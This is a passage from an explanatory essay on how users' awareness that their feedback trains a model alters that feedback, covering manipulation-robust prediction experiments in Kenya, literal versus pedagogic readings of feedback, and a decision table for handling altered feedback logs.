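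A developer could subtract 14 texts from each person's count if everyone sent 14 extra, but some people change their behaviour more easily than others. Including differences that the researchers could not explain, people at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th. A large number of texts may therefore come from a person with the trait that the model is meant to detect, or from someone who is good at gaming the model.

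In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that they had a trait such as a high income. Björkegren and colleagues randomly varied whether the app used the standard or the robust model, and whether participants saw its formula. The table shows the typical error in the payments, pooled over all the traits tested.

| Model | Error with the formula hidden | Error with the formula disclosed |
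|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure increased the standard model's error by 23%. With disclosure, the robust model's error was only 9.3% above that of the standard model without disclosure, so switching models cut the increase by 59%. The gain is convincing when traits are pooled, but the evidence from a single trait is much weaker. For income, the robust model's error with disclosure was $0.19 lower than the standard model's, with standard errors of about $0.20 and $0.18 respectively.

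People shown a vague privacy notice might behave more like the participants who didn't see the formula than those who did. When the app offered money for looking like a high earner without explaining how, participants tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the formula rewarded. Those who saw the formula tended to move in the direction it rewarded, although the estimates for both groups were imprecise.

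The study also gives a reason not to rely on frequent retraining. In a simulation with three behaviours, a standard model had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining on the altered data lowered the error to about 1,490, but the next retraining raised it to 4,200 again, and it kept jumping between high and lower values. The robust model had an error of 6.9. Björkegren and colleagues chose the simulation's figures to show how badly retraining can go, so they aren't typical.

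Paying users to change each signal would be expensive for most companies. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. These respondents expected behaviour to be easier to change than it was, but the costs implied by their predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs. The online appendix by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) tests costs estimated from hypothetical survey questions. For income, the predicted error under disclosure was $3.88 with the standard model, $3.64 with survey costs and $3.59 with measured costs. For intelligence, survey costs brought no improvement.

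Many companies have had notices in place for years and have no record of how users behaved without them. Björkegren and colleagues show how to estimate that behaviour by varying rewards at random and subtracting the predicted response to them. The estimate depends more heavily on the model being right.

For deployment feedback, the approach suggests giving less weight to signals that some users can change much more easily than other users can. Likes would probably count for less, and purchases or edits that people keep would count for more. The developer would still need an anchor sample, because the Kenyan model learned from people whose income and test scores the researchers knew. The Kenyan participants all wanted a larger payment, whereas one chatbot user may want shorter answers and another may want to protect her privacy. The model would therefore have to include what each user is trying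 to achieve, as well as how hard each signal is to change.

### Reading informed feedback as teaching

People who know that a system is learning may choose actions that teach it more, though the corrections so far have treated the change in behaviour as something to remove. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) tested this with games in which players moved around a grid. One experiment analysed 58 people who knew which colours of tile were safe and which lost them points. All of them played for points, but some also knew that another person would watch their moves to try to learn which colours were safe, and that they would earn a bonus based on how well that person did.

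The teachers took routes that made little sense for someone who only wanted to reach the goal. They visited a greater variety of safe colours and revisited places 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the other players, but won about as many points. A standard learning algorithm that treated all moves as ordinary play estimated the tiles' values more accurately from the teachers' moves than from the other players' moves.

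Altered behaviour can therefore be better evidence, depending on what the analyst infers from it. Someone who took repeat visits as a sign of enjoyment would misread the teachers' loops, but the loops helped to show which tiles were safe.

An analyst can read the same action in two ways. The literal reading assumes that people choose what they like. In the form given by *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026),

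P(action | preference) ∝ exp(*β* × reward from the action under that preference)

where *β* measures how reliably people choose the better option. The teaching reading assumes that people choose actions that would lead a literal reader to the right conclusion:

P(action | preference) ∝ P(preference | action, read literally)^*α*

where *α* measures how hard they try to be informative. In both cases, the analyst then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the action to the preference.

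Suppose an assistant offers a woman a formal and a casual draft of an email, and she picks the formal one. Before seeing her choice, the analyst thinks it equally likely that she accepts only formal drafts or that she is happy with either. A person who accepts only formal drafts always picks the formal one. A person who is happy with either picks it half the time. Read literally, her choice leaves a chance of

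0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1) = 33%

that she is happy with either.

Now suppose she is teaching. If she were happy with either, picking the casual draft would prove it to a literal reader, while picking the formal one would leave that reader only 33% sure. With *α* = 1, she would pick the formal draft with probability 0.33 ÷ (1 + 0.33) = 25%. The chance that she is happy with either is then

0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 20%

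With *α* = 4 it falls to about 1%. The conclusion is stronger under the teaching reading because that reading assumes she meant to communicate something by not making the other choice.

### Which misreading costs more

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse for a robot to read a teacher literally or to read an ordinary person as a teacher. They proved that the second mistake is at least as costly in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. Writing *U* for that payoff, with the person first and the robot's reading second, the ranking is

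*U*(teacher, teaching) ≥ *U*(teacher, literal) ≥ *U*(ordinary, literal) ≥ *U*(ordinary, teaching)

Each inequality follows from a definition. The teaching reading is the best response to a teacher, so it does at least as well as the literal reading when the person is teaching. A teacher adapts her behaviour to a literal reader, so she does at least as well with that reader as an ordinary person would. The literal reading is the best response to an ordinary person, so switching to the teaching reading can't improve the result for that person.

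The email example shows why the mistakes differ. If the woman was teaching with *α* = 1, a literal assistant estimates 33% when it should estimate 20%, but it will probably offer a casual draft again and learn more. If she picked a draft without thinking about training, an assistant that assumes strong teaching estimates 1% when it should estimate 33%, so it may never offer her a casual draft again.

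Milli and Dragan then applied both readings to data from the tile experiment. As the proof predicts, reading ordinary players as teachers gave less accurate results than reading teachers literally. The literal reading was slightly more accurate even with people who were trying to teach, although that difference could be due to chance.

Part of the reason is that people told to teach don't all do it the way the formula assumes. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the ordinary players, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the teaching robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The teaching robot was still more accurate, so real teachers must also have departed from the formula in other ways.

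A model that predicts users' actions better doesn't necessarily infer their preferences better. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small dataset, which we can restate as nine chatbot answers, six good and three bad. Users give a thumbs-up to four of the good answers and a thumbs-down to two of the bad ones, and leave the other three unrated. In an accurate model of their behaviour, users leave a third of good answers and a third of bad ones unrated. An analyst who uses this model and starts from even odds gives an unrated answer a 50% chance of being good. In a less accurate model, users leave two-thirds of good answers unrated but still a third of bad ones, and the analyst gets the correct figure of 67%. The model's error happens to offset the analyst's wrong starting odds, which should have been two to one because six of the nine answers are good. A developer should therefore test a model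 of informed users against independent judgements as well as against the users' clicks.

The ranking assumes that the person giving feedback wants the result the system is trained to produce. That is reasonable for a woman training her own email assistant, but less reasonable for users who want to embarrass a company or keep a subject out of its data. It may not be safe to rely on either reading of their feedback.

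Even most willing users probably aren't teaching. If three in ten people teach with *α* = 1 and the rest just choose, the correct estimate in the email example is 30%, close to the 33% from a literal reading. Since few people read notices, a literal reading is the better default for ordinary logs.

Interpreting feedback as teaching is easier to justify when the product makes the feedback's purpose clear. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that communicating through demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the person demonstrating means to convey something. A button labelled "show me more like this" creates some of that understanding, unlike a bare thumbs-up. The thumbs-up for the hated Blink-182 song would have caused no confusion if the button had carried that label.

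Newer robotics research tends to check for signs of imperfect teaching instead of assuming that people teach well. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes methods that flag human input the robot's model can't explain, or detect which features people have taught too little about. The paper then uses that diagnosis to choose questions for the person. Similarly, if a listener gives every punk song a like but leaves most of them early, a music service could ask whether she enjoyed the last song or just wanted others like it. Answering would take her a few seconds and could settle a question that more logging would not.

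### Choosing what to do with the feedback

Whether to keep altered feedback depends on the chosen target (unaware, informed or reflection) and whether something better is available. In the consent example, the analyst could say only that the true like rate was between 46% and 54%. A random sample of 1,000 independent judgements would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so if the company could get one without many refusals, it should use that sample instead of the log to estimate the like rate. If the range were 49% to 51%, the log would be more useful.

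Setting feedback aside for one purpose doesn't mean deleting it, since it may still suit another target.

Every estimate should come with the disclosure details listed earlier, such as the exact wording and dates. The last column of the table lists what else to document in each case.

| Target | Pattern of evidence | What to do | Also document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two models people prefer | Both models ran at the same time under the same notice, and tests found no shift that depends on content | Use as it is | How the company assigned users, and the subjects tested |
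| Which of two models people prefer | The notice changed while the models were running | Model: compare within each period, then average | Number of ratings for each model in each period |
| Unaware | Few users are informed, and consent depends on recorded traits | Reweight by the chance of consent | Consent rate in each group and the largest weight |
| Unaware | Unrecorded privacy concern may drive both consent and ratings | Reweight and report a range; set aside if the range is too wide for the decision | Assumed gap between refusers and similar users who consent |
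| Unaware | Randomised notices shift ratings on some subjects | Model informed and uninformed users separately on those subjects | Share informed under each notice, and how the company measured it |
| Unaware | Nearly everyone is informed, and no comparison group or earlier data exist | Set aside and collect independent judgements | When users first learned of the training, if known |
| Informed | The same notice will stay in force, and most users have taken it in | Use as it is for those who consent; reweight to describe all users | Share informed and share refusing |
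| Informed | The company plans a more prominent notice | Model, using a randomised test of the new notice | Both wordings and where each appears |
| Reflection | Independent judgements differ from the log by a stable amount | Model: anchor the log to the judgements | Date of the sample, and what users heard about its use |
| Reflection | Users press a button whose label asks them to teach the system | Model as teaching, and check against independent judgements | The label, and whether it affects one user's system or everyone's |
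| Reflection | Signals conflict, and no independent judgements exist | Set aside and ask users | Which signals the notice names |
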